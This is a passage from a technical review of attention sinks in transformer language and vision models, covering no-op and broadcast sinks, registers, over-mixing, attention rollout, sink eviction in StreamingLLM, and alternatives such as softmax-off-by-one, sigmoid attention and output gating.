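A null sink reacted differently in a related task, where some tokens had to stay unchanged. The model sent 99% of those tokens' attention to a sink whose vector was about 125 times shorter than the others. Setting that vector to zero left the error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary token's vector raised the error to 0.500, because nearly all of those tokens' attention then delivered an unwanted signal.

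### Two groups of sinks in vision transformers

Fesser and colleagues applied the same measurements to pretrained vision models, including two sizes of DINOv2, a family of image models from Meta. These models add a [CLS] token to the image patches. [CLS] is the main sink in the early layers, but it receives less attention in deeper layers, where image patches become the main sinks. Sinks also varied by head. In the large version of DINOv2, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

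A single model can have both kinds of sink, as the giant version did. Its sinks in early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, as a no-op requires. In deeper layers, the sinks had value vectors of normal length, and their updates had a stable rank near 1.

Fesser and colleagues tested what the groups do by changing sink values in pretrained vision transformers and measuring the effect on the patches' final vectors. The sinks with short vectors behave as null values. It made little difference whether their values were replaced with zero, the head's average sink value, or the sink value from another image, but using an ordinary patch's value or removing attention to the sink was much more disruptive.

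Setting the vectors of the broadcast-like sinks to zero, by contrast, changed the final patches substantially. Replacing a sink's vector with the average sink value, or with a sink value from another image, had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary patch's value. Fesser and colleagues conclude that the shared signal in the heads they tested was largely the same for every image.

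This is the most important result on broadcasts in pretrained models because it shows that a shared update doesn't imply shared information. The sinks were able to broadcast content, since they came late in the network, could attend to the whole image, received attention from many patches, and had vectors long enough to matter. They still mostly sent a constant bias. They may also send some information about the image, but that would be a minor part of the signal in the tested heads.

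The explanation for delimiters in Llama may also apply to sink patches. If massive activations dominate the patches' vectors, normalisation makes their inputs to the next attention layer similar, whatever other information they have gathered. The [CLS] token starts with the same learned vector for every image, so its first-layer value is also the same for every image, but it collects information about the image as it passes through the network. By the time it carries the most information, other tokens are the main sinks.

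### Registers and global information

The view that sinks collect global information in vision models goes back to *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2024). According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, the paper found that models reuse image patches that contain little information, using them for internal computation, and that this gives those patches unusually long vectors. Adding registers, extra tokens with no image content, removed these long vectors from the patches. The natural interpretation is that the model needs somewhere to store information about the whole image and uses patches whose own content can be lost with little harm.

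A patch can store global information without broadcasting it to other tokens. An outside classifier could read a good summary of the image from the patch even if the attention heads that read the patch receive almost none of that information. The summary reaches other tokens only if it survives normalisation and multiplication by the value matrix.

Fesser and colleagues found that registers in the giant DINOv2 took over most of the attention that had gone to [CLS] and patch sinks, and that they fell into the same two groups. Most had short value vectors, and a smaller number had value vectors of normal length and updates of rank close to one. A register can therefore serve as a no-op in one head and send a shared signal in another. The grouping uses only the length of the value vector and the rank of the update, so it doesn't show whether that signal varies with the image.

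Yoo and colleagues cite work suggesting that, in models that process images and text together, visual sinks from the image encoder carry rough information about the whole image, unlike those that form inside the language model. Every patch in an image encoder can attend to every other, which makes it easier for sinks there to collect this information.

Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, studied the second kind in 25 vision-language models. Image tokens developed massive activations in only ten of them. In nine of those ten, a token with a massive activation was almost always an attention sink too. The position of the affected token varied with the image. The token could still send the same constant vector from each position, so this variation alone doesn't show that it broadcasts content.

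Several of their findings suggest that these hubs aren't summaries. The tokens that become hubs are mostly the ones that share least with the rest of the image before the language model processes them. They also depend on attending to the text's sink. In almost all the models, blocking this attention prevented the massive activation in 75 to 100% of images. The attention moved to image tokens with value vectors 1.9 to 6.5 times as long, and information from those tokens overwrote the state that would have triggered the massive activation. A visual hub therefore seems to form where a token has taken in little information from other image tokens.

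The models' answers also mostly stayed the same when the hubs changed. Ngnawé and colleagues could create or remove massive activations by altering each pixel value by at most 1/255, and yes/no answers stayed the same in 93 to 100% of attempts. In another experiment, they removed the part of a token's vector that triggers the massive activation, which greatly reduced the number of massive activations, and eight of the ten models kept their outputs. A yes/no question is a coarse test, and other tokens may have supplied the same information, but if the hubs were a vital broadcast channel, removing them should have had a more noticeable effect on the outputs.

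They also found a problem with a common test for visual sinks, which compares certain coordinates with the rest of the same token's vector. The test selected 83 to 100% of image tokens in 21 of the 25 models. Yoo and colleagues saw the same problem in Qwen2.5-Omni, where the test marked tokens that depicted a helicopter as sinks in a question about a helicopter. Studies that use this test could find image content in "sinks" because the test selects most of the image.

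### Tags from sinks later in the text

The strongest proposal for a useful signal in language models concerns sinks that appear after the first token. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) calls the mechanism "catch, tag and release", after the method biologists use to track fish. A group of later tokens attends to the sink, and the attention head adds the sink's vector to each of them as a tag. The tokens carry this tag in their residual streams, where a later layer can use it to pick out the group.

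They demonstrate the idea with a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a [SEP] token and ignores those before it. The model represents a number $x$ as $(x, -1)$ and [SEP] as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large. The first coordinate holds the number and the second holds the tag. Take the sequence 0.5, 0.9, [SEP], 0.2, 0.4, with $s = 20$:

1. In the first layer, the attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. For 0.2 and 0.4, the score with [SEP] is 20, while their scores with numbers are all below 1.4. They therefore give [SEP] nearly all their attention.
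2. The value matrix keeps only the second coordinate and reverses its sign, so [SEP] sends $(0, 20)$. This turns the two numbers into $(0.2, 19)$ and $(0.4, 19)$.
3. The causal mask prevents 0.5 and 0.9 from attending to [SEP]. Their second coordinate becomes 0, and so does that of [SEP] itself.
4. In the second layer, the last token attends only to tokens with a large second coordinate, and gives each the same weight. It reads their first coordinates and outputs their average, 0.3.

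This construction solves the task by marking which tokens belong together. [SEP] sends the same vector in every sequence, so its value is a constant bias. The causal mask prevents tokens before [SEP] from receiving this vector, so the second layer can tell the two groups apart by which tokens received it. If we looked only at the value vector, the three-way distinction would miss that a constant bias can be useful when it reaches only some tokens.

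The proof also doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' claim that simple tasks such as averaging require the mechanism. It shows only that a particular set of weights gives the right answer, and other weights might solve the task without a sink. Ran-Milo's theorem about no-op sinks is stronger in this respect because it covers every single-layer softmax model that solves its task well enough.

Their evidence from a real model comes from Microsoft's language model Phi-3 Medium, where one head in layer 3 had two sinks. When they plotted the head's outputs along the main directions of variation, the tokens formed two clusters according to which sink they had attended to. The two sinks therefore send different vectors, and similar clusters were still visible in layer 17. However, an early layer's output stays in the residual stream by default, so the clusters could persist without any later layer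 using them.

To test whether the model uses the tags, Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of removing half its weights. The method that preserves the main shared directions in each weight matrix kept the sinks, while the other two lost some of them. All three versions scored about the same on a multiple-choice exam when the prompt contained no worked examples. With more examples, the version that kept its sinks scored highest, and one of the others didn't improve. Tags could explain this, because a model has to tell the examples apart. But losing those shared directions also damages other computations, and learning from examples may be more sensitive to this damage than answering directly.

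Swapping the two sinks' value vectors would test the idea more directly. If later layers use the tags to group tokens, the swap should make the model treat tokens from the first group as if they belonged to the second. Comparing the same sink across many prompts would also show whether each tag carries information about the text or only marks a boundary.

### Whether delimiters summarise the text before them

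A full stop can attend to the whole sentence before it, so it could in principle pass a summary of that sentence to later tokens. This would be a content broadcast, and it would make a text's delimiters local hubs, each covering one passage. However, the vision sinks show that being in the right position isn't enough for a token to do this.

Delimiters such as full stops and newlines seem to become sinks in Llama because they mostly attend to themselves in the early layers. This also seems to make them poor summaries of a sentence, because they gather little information from it to pass on.

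A delimiter with a massive activation can still gather information in later layers, because it continues to attend to earlier tokens and every layer adds the result to its residual stream. But normalisation then shrinks any summary of those tokens almost to zero, so the delimiter sends nearly the same vector after every sentence. In Llama-2-7B, the massive activation disappears only at the end of layer 31, so only one attention layer could read the summary at its normal size.

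Delimiters without massive activations don't have this problem. They can carry information from the sentence to later tokens, and some may attract a fair amount of attention for that reason. Finding these would require replacing a full stop's value vector with that of a full stop from a different sentence and checking whether later predictions shift towards that sentence.

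## How a sink changes mixing across layers

An attention head blends the value vectors of the tokens it attends to, and a deep model repeats this in every layer. Lee compares this to stirring dollops of paint, which swirl together at first but eventually become one colour. The equivalent in a transformer is over-mixing, the loss of differences between tokens after repeated averaging. If each layer moved every token's vector halfway towards the average of all the vectors, the differences would halve each time and shrink to less than a thousandth of their original size after ten layers.

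Real layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so tokens keep more of their own content. The result that tokens collapse at an exponential rate applies to simplified transformers without residual connections or non-linear parts. A narrower problem, called representational collapse, can still occur in full models. If a text ends with the same token twice, the vectors of those two tokens can become nearly identical as the text before them grows. Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn attention sinks to slow both kinds of collapse.

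### How far a change in one token can reach

When mixing is strong, changing one token changes many others. Barbero and colleagues therefore measure mixing by the derivative of token $j$'s final vector with respect to token $i$'s starting vector. By the chain rule, a change has to pass through some token at each layer, so the derivative is a sum over all the routes it could take. With one head per layer, this gives the bound

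$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(A^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}} + \delta_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}}\right)$$

where each path starts at $k_0 = i$ and ends at $k_L = j$. The term $\delta$ is 1 when the path stays at the same token, which represents the residual connection, and 0 otherwise. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can stretch a change. In a layer with several heads, their attention weights add up.

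We can calculate the sum for the four-token example by using the same head in two layers. The table shows the three paths from "The" to "sat". For the last column, we remove BOS and scale up the remaining weights so that each attention row sums to 1 again.

| Path | With BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| The → The → sat | 0.055 | 0.333 |
| The → cat → sat | 0.030 | 0.500 |
| The → sat → sat | 0.053 | 0.194 |
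| Sum | 0.14 | 1.03 |

The sum is about seven times as large without BOS. BOS can't attend to "The", so no path from "The" can go through BOS, and any attention that goes to BOS can't spread the change. This is true whatever BOS's value vector contains, so a sink that adds a constant bias limits the spread of changes just as much as one that adds nothing.

However, this upper bound is loose. If $C$ were 2, the factor $C^L$ would exceed four billion in a model with 32 layers. A sink that lowers the sum therefore lowers the bound on a token's influence, but doesn't necessarily lower the influence itself.

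To keep the formula readable, Barbero and colleagues also treat the attention weights as fixed. In a real model, changing a word changes its key, which can draw attention away from the sink or from other words. Value vectors enter the bound only through $C$, so a path with high attention weights contributes a lot to the bound even if the tokens along it have very short value vectors. The bound leaves out layer normalisation too.

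### Changing one word in Gemma 7B

To test this on a real model, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a passage about Shakespeare and changed "greatest" to "best". This kept the number of tokens the same, so they could compare each token's vector before and after the change, layer by layer. Removing BOS from the start of the passage made the change affect other tokens' vectors much more. It also made the attention patterns smoother in the four heads they show.

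In a second experiment, Gemma was asked to add up increasingly long lists of numbers. The final vectors were more spread out around their average when the prompt included BOS, and this difference in spread grew with the length of the list. Some of the difference could come from a few unusually long vectors, since the measure of spread depends on the vectors' length as well as their direction.

The main problem with both experiments is that removing BOS may damage the model in other ways. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models with BOS always in first position and then removed it, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, raising perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. If Gemma depends on BOS to a similar degree, the wider spread might result from general damage to the model. The results fit the over-mixing account, but they are weak evidence that an intact model needs its sink to prevent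 over-mixing.

### Model size, context length and data packing

More layers, more heads or longer texts create more paths, so Barbero and colleagues expected them to lead to stronger sinks. The Llama 3.1 models fit this prediction. At a threshold of 0.8, the sink rate rises from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. But there are only three models, and the larger ones also have more heads per layer, so the trend can't be attributed to depth alone.

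A controlled experiment tested the effect of context length on sinks in models of about 120 million parameters, each trained on 5 billion tokens. Only the length of the training texts varied. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many, though the increase levelled off as the texts got longer still. All the models reached a similar loss.

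They also tested data packing, which joins documents into fixed-length training sequences. An ordinary causal mask lets tokens attend to earlier documents in the same sequence, but a document mask prevents this. The table shows the first token's sink rate in models trained on 30 billion tokens.

| Training setup | Test text with BOS | Test text without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, no separate BOS | 65.10% | 65.15% |
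| Causal mask, BOS always first in the sequence | 90.84% | 0.05% |
| Document mask, no separate BOS | not given | 28.23% |
| Document mask, BOS before each document | 83.33% | 50.24% |
| Document mask, BOS always first in the sequence | 90.56% | 0.00% |

A sink doesn't require BOS, since one forms at the first token even when training includes no BOS. The drop in the sink rate from 65% to 28% under a document mask also fits the context-length result, since the mask leaves each token with less text to attend to. Over-mixing doesn't explain why adding BOS before each document raises the rate to 83%, because this hardly changes how much text there is to mix. More likely, BOS makes a good sink because it is always the same token and so has a constant key.

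The no-op account could also explain the context-length trend, even if over-mixing were never a problem. A longer text contains more tokens irrelevant to any particular head, so the head has more need for a sink.

### Why path-based scores exaggerate the first token

The path sum has a close relative called attention rollout, which people use to estimate how much each input token contributes to a later one. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe the original version, by Abnar and Zuidema, which gives attention and the residual connection equal weight in every layer and multiplies the results:

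$$P = R^{(L)} \cdots R^{(1)}, \qquad R^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 A^{(\ell)}$$

We can think of attention rollout as a random walk backwards through the layers. At each layer, the walk either stays at its current token or jumps to another, with probabilities given by the attention weights. A token's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends there.

Under the causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so a walk that reaches it can never leave. In the theory of random walks, this makes it an absorbing state. Suppose every other token gives BOS 0.8 of its attention. At each layer, the walk moves to BOS with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and avoids it with probability 0.6. After ten layers, BOS's share is

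$$1 - 0.6^{10} \approx 0.994$$

This calculation doesn't use BOS's value vector. If that vector were zero in every head, BOS would contribute nothing to any other token, yet rollout would still assign it 99.4% of the influence. The next table shows that BOS can dominate rollout without receiving much attention.

| Attention that each token gives BOS | After 1 layer | After 10 layers | After 32 layers |
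|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.99% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 80% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 40% | 81% |

PageRank, the score that Google used to rank web pages, has a similar problem. It also follows links at random, but at each step it jumps to a random node with some probability, usually 15%, so no node can absorb the whole walk. In a long text where every token gives BOS 0.8 of its attention, BOS's score $p$ satisfies $p = 0.85\,(p + 0.8(1-p))$, which gives about 0.82. If every token gave BOS only 0.1, $p$ would still be about 0.36. The random jumps make the score less extreme, but it still doesn't reflect what BOS sends.

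A path-based score can even find a hub where no head has a sink. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) considers a causal transformer in which every token spreads its attention evenly. Without residual connections, the influence of a token at position $x$, measured as a fraction of the text, has density

$$\rho_L(x) = \frac{1}{(L-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{L-1}$$

after $L$ layers. With one layer, the density is flat, so the first 1% of the text has 1% of the influence. Integrating the formula gives that part of the text 51% after five layers and 98% after ten. The paper calls this geometry the true origin of attention sinks. But no head in the calculation prefers the first token, so the result shows how mixing alone can produce a hub in a path-based score. It doesn't explain why trained heads give the first token 80% of their attention.

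Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, if the model's matrices stay within certain limits, the cumulative attention from every token converges to the first token as layers are added, whatever the text. This happens because softmax never sets a permitted weight to zero. Convergence is slower but still occurs when each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. If all tokens can attend to a shared prefix, the cumulative attention ends up spread over the prefix tokens. Gu and colleagues had found attention sinks in the same places, on the first token of the whole text without a shared prefix and on all the prefix tokens with one. This match suggests that a token's place in the graph helps determine where sinks form.

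Gladia Research Group's blog post goes further and argues that sinks are a built-in bias of causal transformers, rather than a useful feature that models learn. It says training favours the same early tokens because gradients flow back along the same paths. The strictest version of the argument assumes that tokens don't attend to themselves, but then repeatedly multiplying the attention matrix would eventually reduce every entry to zero. Influence collects at the first token only because that token's weight on itself is 1. Ran-Milo's experiments also suggest that the causal mask isn't sufficient to produce sinks, since the ReLU models had the same mask and no sinks. The mask may explain why the sink is usually the first token, but not why a model needs one.

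Herasimchyk and colleagues show how much the choice of rollout matters. They replace the fixed half with an attention share $\lambda_\ell$ for each layer:

$$R^{(\ell)} = (1-\lambda_\ell)\,I + \lambda_\ell A^{(\ell)}$$

They prove, under similar limits on the matrices, that influence collapses onto the first token in an infinitely deep model if the $\lambda_\ell$ add up to infinity, but not if their sum is finite. Any fixed positive share, including one half, therefore leads to collapse. The theorem doesn't establish how close a real model with a few dozen layers comes to this.

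They estimated $\lambda_\ell$ from the attention and residual vectors of pretrained models, and also used the value and output matrices for models with rotary position encoding. They then compared the resulting rollout with each token's measured influence on the output across 30 combinations of models and datasets. The average distance between the two profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for rollout based on attention alone, and fixing $\lambda_\ell$ at one half did about as badly. The profiles from the estimated $\lambda_\ell$ were often U-shaped, with more influence for early and recent tokens than for those in the middle. Early tokens therefore have more influence than average, but less than the near-total share that standard rollout gives them.

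### Fewer mixed tokens, but more similar ones

Reducing mixing and keeping tokens different are separate effects, and a sink can have one without the other. A head that uses the sink as a no-op has both effects, because the tokens receive little from each other and stay as different as they were.

Now suppose the sink has a large value vector $u$ and every token receives all of it. The differences between token vectors stay the same, but they become smaller relative to the vectors' lengths. For example, suppose two tokens have the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Layer normalisation then rescales them to their original length, which shrinks the difference between them to a fifth of its original size. Later heads would need larger query and key weights to distinguish the tokens as well as before.

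In practice, tokens receive different multiples of $u$, so the differences between them do change, but only along the direction of $u$.

The shared vector makes tokens similar without passing information between them, so cosine similarity between tokens is a poor measure of how much they have mixed. The path bound measures how far changes spread, so it would not detect this kind of similarity.

### Compressed representations in the middle layers

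Another line of research seems to link sinks with a loss of differences. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, put the vectors of all the tokens in a layer into one matrix and measured how evenly they extend in different directions. Their measure is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

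where $\sigma_j$ are the matrix's singular values. Low entropy means that most of the matrix lies along a few directions. In six models, entropy fell below 0.5 bits at the same layers where BOS developed massive activations and the sink rate rose to nearly 1. Changes in the length of the BOS vector had an average correlation of −0.9 with entropy and 0.58 with the sink rate.

They also prove that massive activations must lower the entropy. If $x_1$ is the BOS vector and $\theta_i$ is the angle between it and token $i$'s vector, then

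$$\sigma_1^2 \ge \lVert x_1\rVert^2 + \sum_{i>1} \lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

The left side is the largest total squared length the vectors can have along any single direction. The right side is their total squared length along the direction of BOS, so it can't be larger than the left.

This inequality applies to the whole matrix, including BOS. For example, 100 tokens with perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an entropy of 6.6 bits. Lengthening the BOS vector to 1,000 reduces the entropy to about 0.002 bits, even though the other 99 vectors haven't changed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the BOS term accounts for nearly all of the effect in the compressed layers. The compression they measure therefore mostly reflects the length of one vector, and doesn't show that the other tokens have lost information. Recomputing the entropy without BOS would be a better test of that.

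In Llama 3 8B, removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to BOS eliminated the massive activation. The sink rate fell from between 0.85 and 1 to zero, and entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. This is good evidence that massive activations cause both the sinks and the drop in entropy in that model. It doesn't show that sinks in general require them, since Sun and colleagues trained models with many sinks and much smaller activations.

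Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide a model's work into three phases. In the first phase, which covers up to 20% of the layers, heads spread their attention widely and mix information. From there to about 85% of the depth, sinks nearly stop the mixing. In the last layers, vector lengths even out, and many heads attend to particular positions, such as the token itself or the one before it. Sinks in the middle phase vary with the prompt, while early mixing hardly does.

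Other results in the same paper suggest that the middle layers keep useful information. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's vectors worked best at 25–75% of the depth, whereas next-token prediction kept improving until the last layer. The classification peak would be surprising if over-mixing or compression had erased the content of the text.

The claim that mixing nearly stops may be too strong, though, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use a threshold of only 0.3 for attention to BOS. A head that gives BOS half its attention passes this threshold but can still mix a lot of information with the other half. Barbero and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8, which may be why they found weaker sinks in the middle layers of Llama 3.1.

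### Sinks as a way to ignore distant text

Sun and colleagues propose that sinks help heads focus on nearby tokens. They observe that, apart from the sink, sink heads attend mostly to tokens close to the current token. Local sentence structure often matters more for predicting the next word than distant text does, and they suggest that attending to the sink lets a head ignore distant text when it isn't useful.

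A sink can set a threshold that a token's score has to exceed before the head responds to it. Suppose, for example, that a head can attend to 1,000 distant tokens with scores of 0 and a sink with a score of 9. If no nearby token matches, the sink gets 89% of the attention and the distant tokens share 11%. Without the sink, the distant tokens would get all of the attention, and the head would output an average of 1,000 irrelevant tokens. If the sink is present and a nearby token matches with a score of 12, that token gets 95% of the attention and the distant tokens share less than 1%.

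Adding a sink reduces the weights of all other tokens by the same factor, because softmax makes the ratio between two tokens' weights depend only on the difference in their scores. Any preference for nearby tokens must therefore come from the queries and keys. The sink limits what the head writes when no nearby token matches the query. On this reading, the short-range account is a special case of the no-op account.

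The evidence comes from 7-billion-parameter models that Sun and colleagues trained with the loss restricted to certain positions.

| Positions included in the loss | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

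Raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 hardly changed the sink rate, but leaving out the early positions reduced it sharply. The first result seems to conflict with the context-length trend that Barbero and colleagues found. Both findings could be right if the trend levels off early, since their models with almost no sinks were trained on texts of only 128 tokens. Their models were also about 60 times smaller and were trained on a twentieth as much text.

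The second result is harder to reconcile with over-mixing. When a model was trained to predict only after at least 1,000 tokens, most of its sinks disappeared and its perplexity matched the baseline. If sinks prevent over-mixing, this model should need them at least as much as the baseline does, because it has as many layers and more text to mix.

However, the sink rates were measured on 64-token texts. The models in the last four rows never learned to predict tokens that early in a text, so their attention there may not show how they behave after 1,000 tokens. Two of them also had peak activations about ten times as large as the baseline's, so they were still giving some tokens very unusual vectors. They could have strong sinks in long texts that a 64-token test wouldn't detect.

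Attention to the first token reduces mixing, but it is less clear that models learn sinks for this reason. The reduction could also be a side effect of heads using the sink as a no-op. If preventing over-mixing were the main reason, deeper models should develop stronger sinks even when head size, training text and number of heads per layer are held fixed. The Llama comparison can't establish this. It would also help to measure sinks in the long-context models on texts of several thousand tokens. Few sinks there would support the short-range account, while many would remove the best evidence against the over-mixing explanation.

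## What happens when the sink is removed or replaced

Researchers can remove the sink from a trained model to test whether that model depends on it. They can also train a new model under conditions that make a sink less likely to form, which tests whether a transformer needs one at all.

### Removing the first tokens from a trained model

Xiao and colleagues wanted language models to run indefinitely, as in a day-long conversation, without storing the keys and values of every earlier token. Window attention limits storage by keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache, but perplexity jumps as soon as the text outgrows the cache and the first tokens drop out.

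The table shows perplexity on 400,000 tokens of text from books. The cache size is the same in both columns, so keeping the first token means dropping one recent token.

| Model | Recent tokens only | Recent tokens and the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 |

Without its first token, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 3,360, which is as bad as guessing among 3,360 equally likely tokens and makes the model useless. Falcon-7B's perplexity rises by about half, a serious but much smaller loss. Models therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on the first token.

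Xiao and colleagues tested whether the content of the first four tokens matters by replacing them with line breaks. On one book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with window attention alone, 5.40 with the original four tokens kept, and 5.60 with line breaks in their place. This suggests that the tokens' position matters more than their content. Line breaks are an imperfect test, because they often become sinks in Llama models wherever they appear, but Sun and colleagues' finding that nearly any token triggers massive activations in first position supports the same conclusion.

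The model doesn't need the original first token. In a slower method, Xiao and colleagues recomputed all the keys and values from the recent tokens alone each time the model generated a token. Perplexity stayed low, even though this method drops the start of the text just as window attention does. This is probably because the oldest token in the window has nothing before it, so it attends only to itself and becomes a new sink.

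Xiao and colleagues' method, StreamingLLM, avoids the recomputation by keeping the first four tokens and the most recent ones in the cache. It is up to 22.2 times faster than recomputing, and it kept models stable on texts of 4 million tokens. The models still can't use anything that has left the cache, so StreamingLLM doesn't extend their memory.

### Why losing an empty token does damage

Removing a sink $s$ from the softmax takes its term out of the denominator. The other weights then have to sum to 1 by themselves, so each of them grows:

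$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{is}}$$

If the sink had 0.9 of the attention, removing it makes every other weight ten times as large. In the four-token example with a short BOS vector, the length of the update to "The" grows from at most 0.145 to 1. In Llama-2-7B, the remaining weights grow like this in most heads at once.

In Fesser and colleagues' small model, where some tokens had to stay unchanged, zeroing the sink's value vector made no difference, but removing the sink from the softmax raised the error from 0.019 to 0.144. The outputs of the tokens that relied on the sink changed about six times as much as those of the other tokens. The sink's value vector had contributed almost nothing to the outputs, so the harm came from the softmax redistributing the sink's attention to other tokens.

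In a real language model, eviction also removes any constant bias that the sink supplies. Losing that bias probably contributes to the collapse, because shrinking the first token's value vector in Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity even though the model could still attend to the token. Eviction experiments can't separate the effect of losing the bias from the effect of no longer being able to attend to the sink. They also can't show that transformers need sinks, because all these models were trained with a first token they could attend to.

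### Sinks that aren't part of the text

Xiao and colleagues also trained three models with 160 million parameters from scratch. One used ordinary softmax. Another had an extra learned token at the start of every training text, to serve as a dedicated sink. The remaining model used "softmax-off-by-one", which adds 1 to the denominator:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

The extra 1 in the softmax denominator acts like a token whose key and value are both zero. The weights on the real tokens now sum to less than 1, so a head can in principle give all of them near-zero weight. The table gives each model's perplexity with different numbers of initial tokens in a cache of 1,024 tokens.

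| Model | No initial tokens | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 |
| Softmax-off-by-one | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

With the learned token as its only sink, the model predicted text as well as the ordinary model did with four sink tokens. It also depended far more on its sink than the ordinary model did, so training a model with a dedicated sink makes evicting that sink more harmful.

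The invisible token worked less well, and the model that used it still relied on real initial tokens. One possible reason is that the invisible token's score is always zero. If the 1,024 tokens in the cache also score zero, it gets only 0.1% of the attention. For it to get 90%, those tokens would all have to score about −9.

A learned sink logit removes this limitation by replacing the 1 in the denominator with $\exp(b)$, where $b$ is a number that each head learns during training. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use this design. With $b = 9$, the invisible sink would get 89% of the attention when all 1,024 tokens score zero. A head can still respond to a relevant token by giving it a higher score than $b$.

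Determining what the sink logit contributes requires comparing a released model with a similar one trained without it. The closest comparison is Gu and colleagues' experiment with an extra learned key in each head, which replaced the first token as the sink. Their extra key is slightly more flexible than a sink logit because its score can vary with the query.

These designs remove the hub from the attention graph but keep its function. An invisible sink has no node, so its only trace in the graph is that each token's weights sum to less than 1. The missing share is the attention that a BOS token would otherwise receive. Registers keep the hub in the graph but move it to a token with no content, where it can still work as a no-op or send a shared signal.

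### Attention without a fixed total

Gu and colleagues removed the constraint that the weights must sum to 1. In sigmoid attention without normalisation, each weight depends only on its own score:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-s_{ij})}$$

Without softmax normalisation, a token's attention weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, so all of them can be close to zero. Models of up to 1 billion parameters trained this way formed no attention sinks. Ran-Milo's ReLU models, whose weights also had no fixed total, formed none on an artificial task. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks result at least partly from softmax normalisation.

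Comparing sink rates between softmax and sigmoid attention requires care, because a weight of 0.3 means that a token gets 30% of the attention under softmax but could be the smallest weight in the row under sigmoid.

A model without sinks is evidence that transformers don't need them only if it predicts about as well as a comparable model with sinks. Gu and colleagues trained small softmax models that differed only in weight decay. The sink rate was 18% at the usual setting of 0.1 and 41% at 0.5, with similar losses of 3.73 and 3.80. At 5.0, the sink rate fell to 0.01%, but the loss rose to 5.24.

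### Output gates

A gate gives a head a direct way to write nothing. The head computes its attention weights with softmax as usual, and then multiplies the result by a learned factor for each coordinate:

$$\tilde o_i = \sigma(W_g\, x_i) \odot \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which keeps each factor between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The factors depend on the query token, $x_i$. If they are close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to that token's representation, regardless of which tokens the head attends to.

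Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested several kinds of gate in 15-billion-parameter models. Rizwan and colleagues list the results:

| Gate | Attention to the first token | Average largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
| On the output, but shared across heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 |
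| The same for every input | 36.4% | 471 |

The less successful gates show what the sink was doing. A gate that is the same for every input can't switch a head off for only some tokens. A gate shared across heads can't switch off one head while another is working. A gate on the value vectors acts before the head combines them, so it can't depend on the query token. The sink nearly disappeared only when the gate could switch off each head separately for particular query tokens, as the no-op account predicts.

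The best gate's average value was 0.116, so it was mostly closed. When Qiu and colleagues extended both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated one also scored higher on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, with 58.8 compared with 31.7 for the ungated one. A large language model can therefore do well with very little attention to its first token. Some of the hub may remain, though, since the first token's 4.8% of attention is still several times the even share in a text of a thousand tokens.

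Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own training experiments. They describe sinks as a way to adjust each head's output from token to token, as a gate does. They also find that they can suppress sinks without making the model worse at predicting text.

Gates also make attention graphs harder to interpret. In an ordinary model, an idle head's attention goes mostly to the sink, where it is easy to recognise. In a gated model, an idle head might put half its attention on a noun while its gate multiplies the head's output by nearly zero. The graph would show a strong edge from the noun even though almost no information travels along it.

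### Gates and a global pathway in an image model

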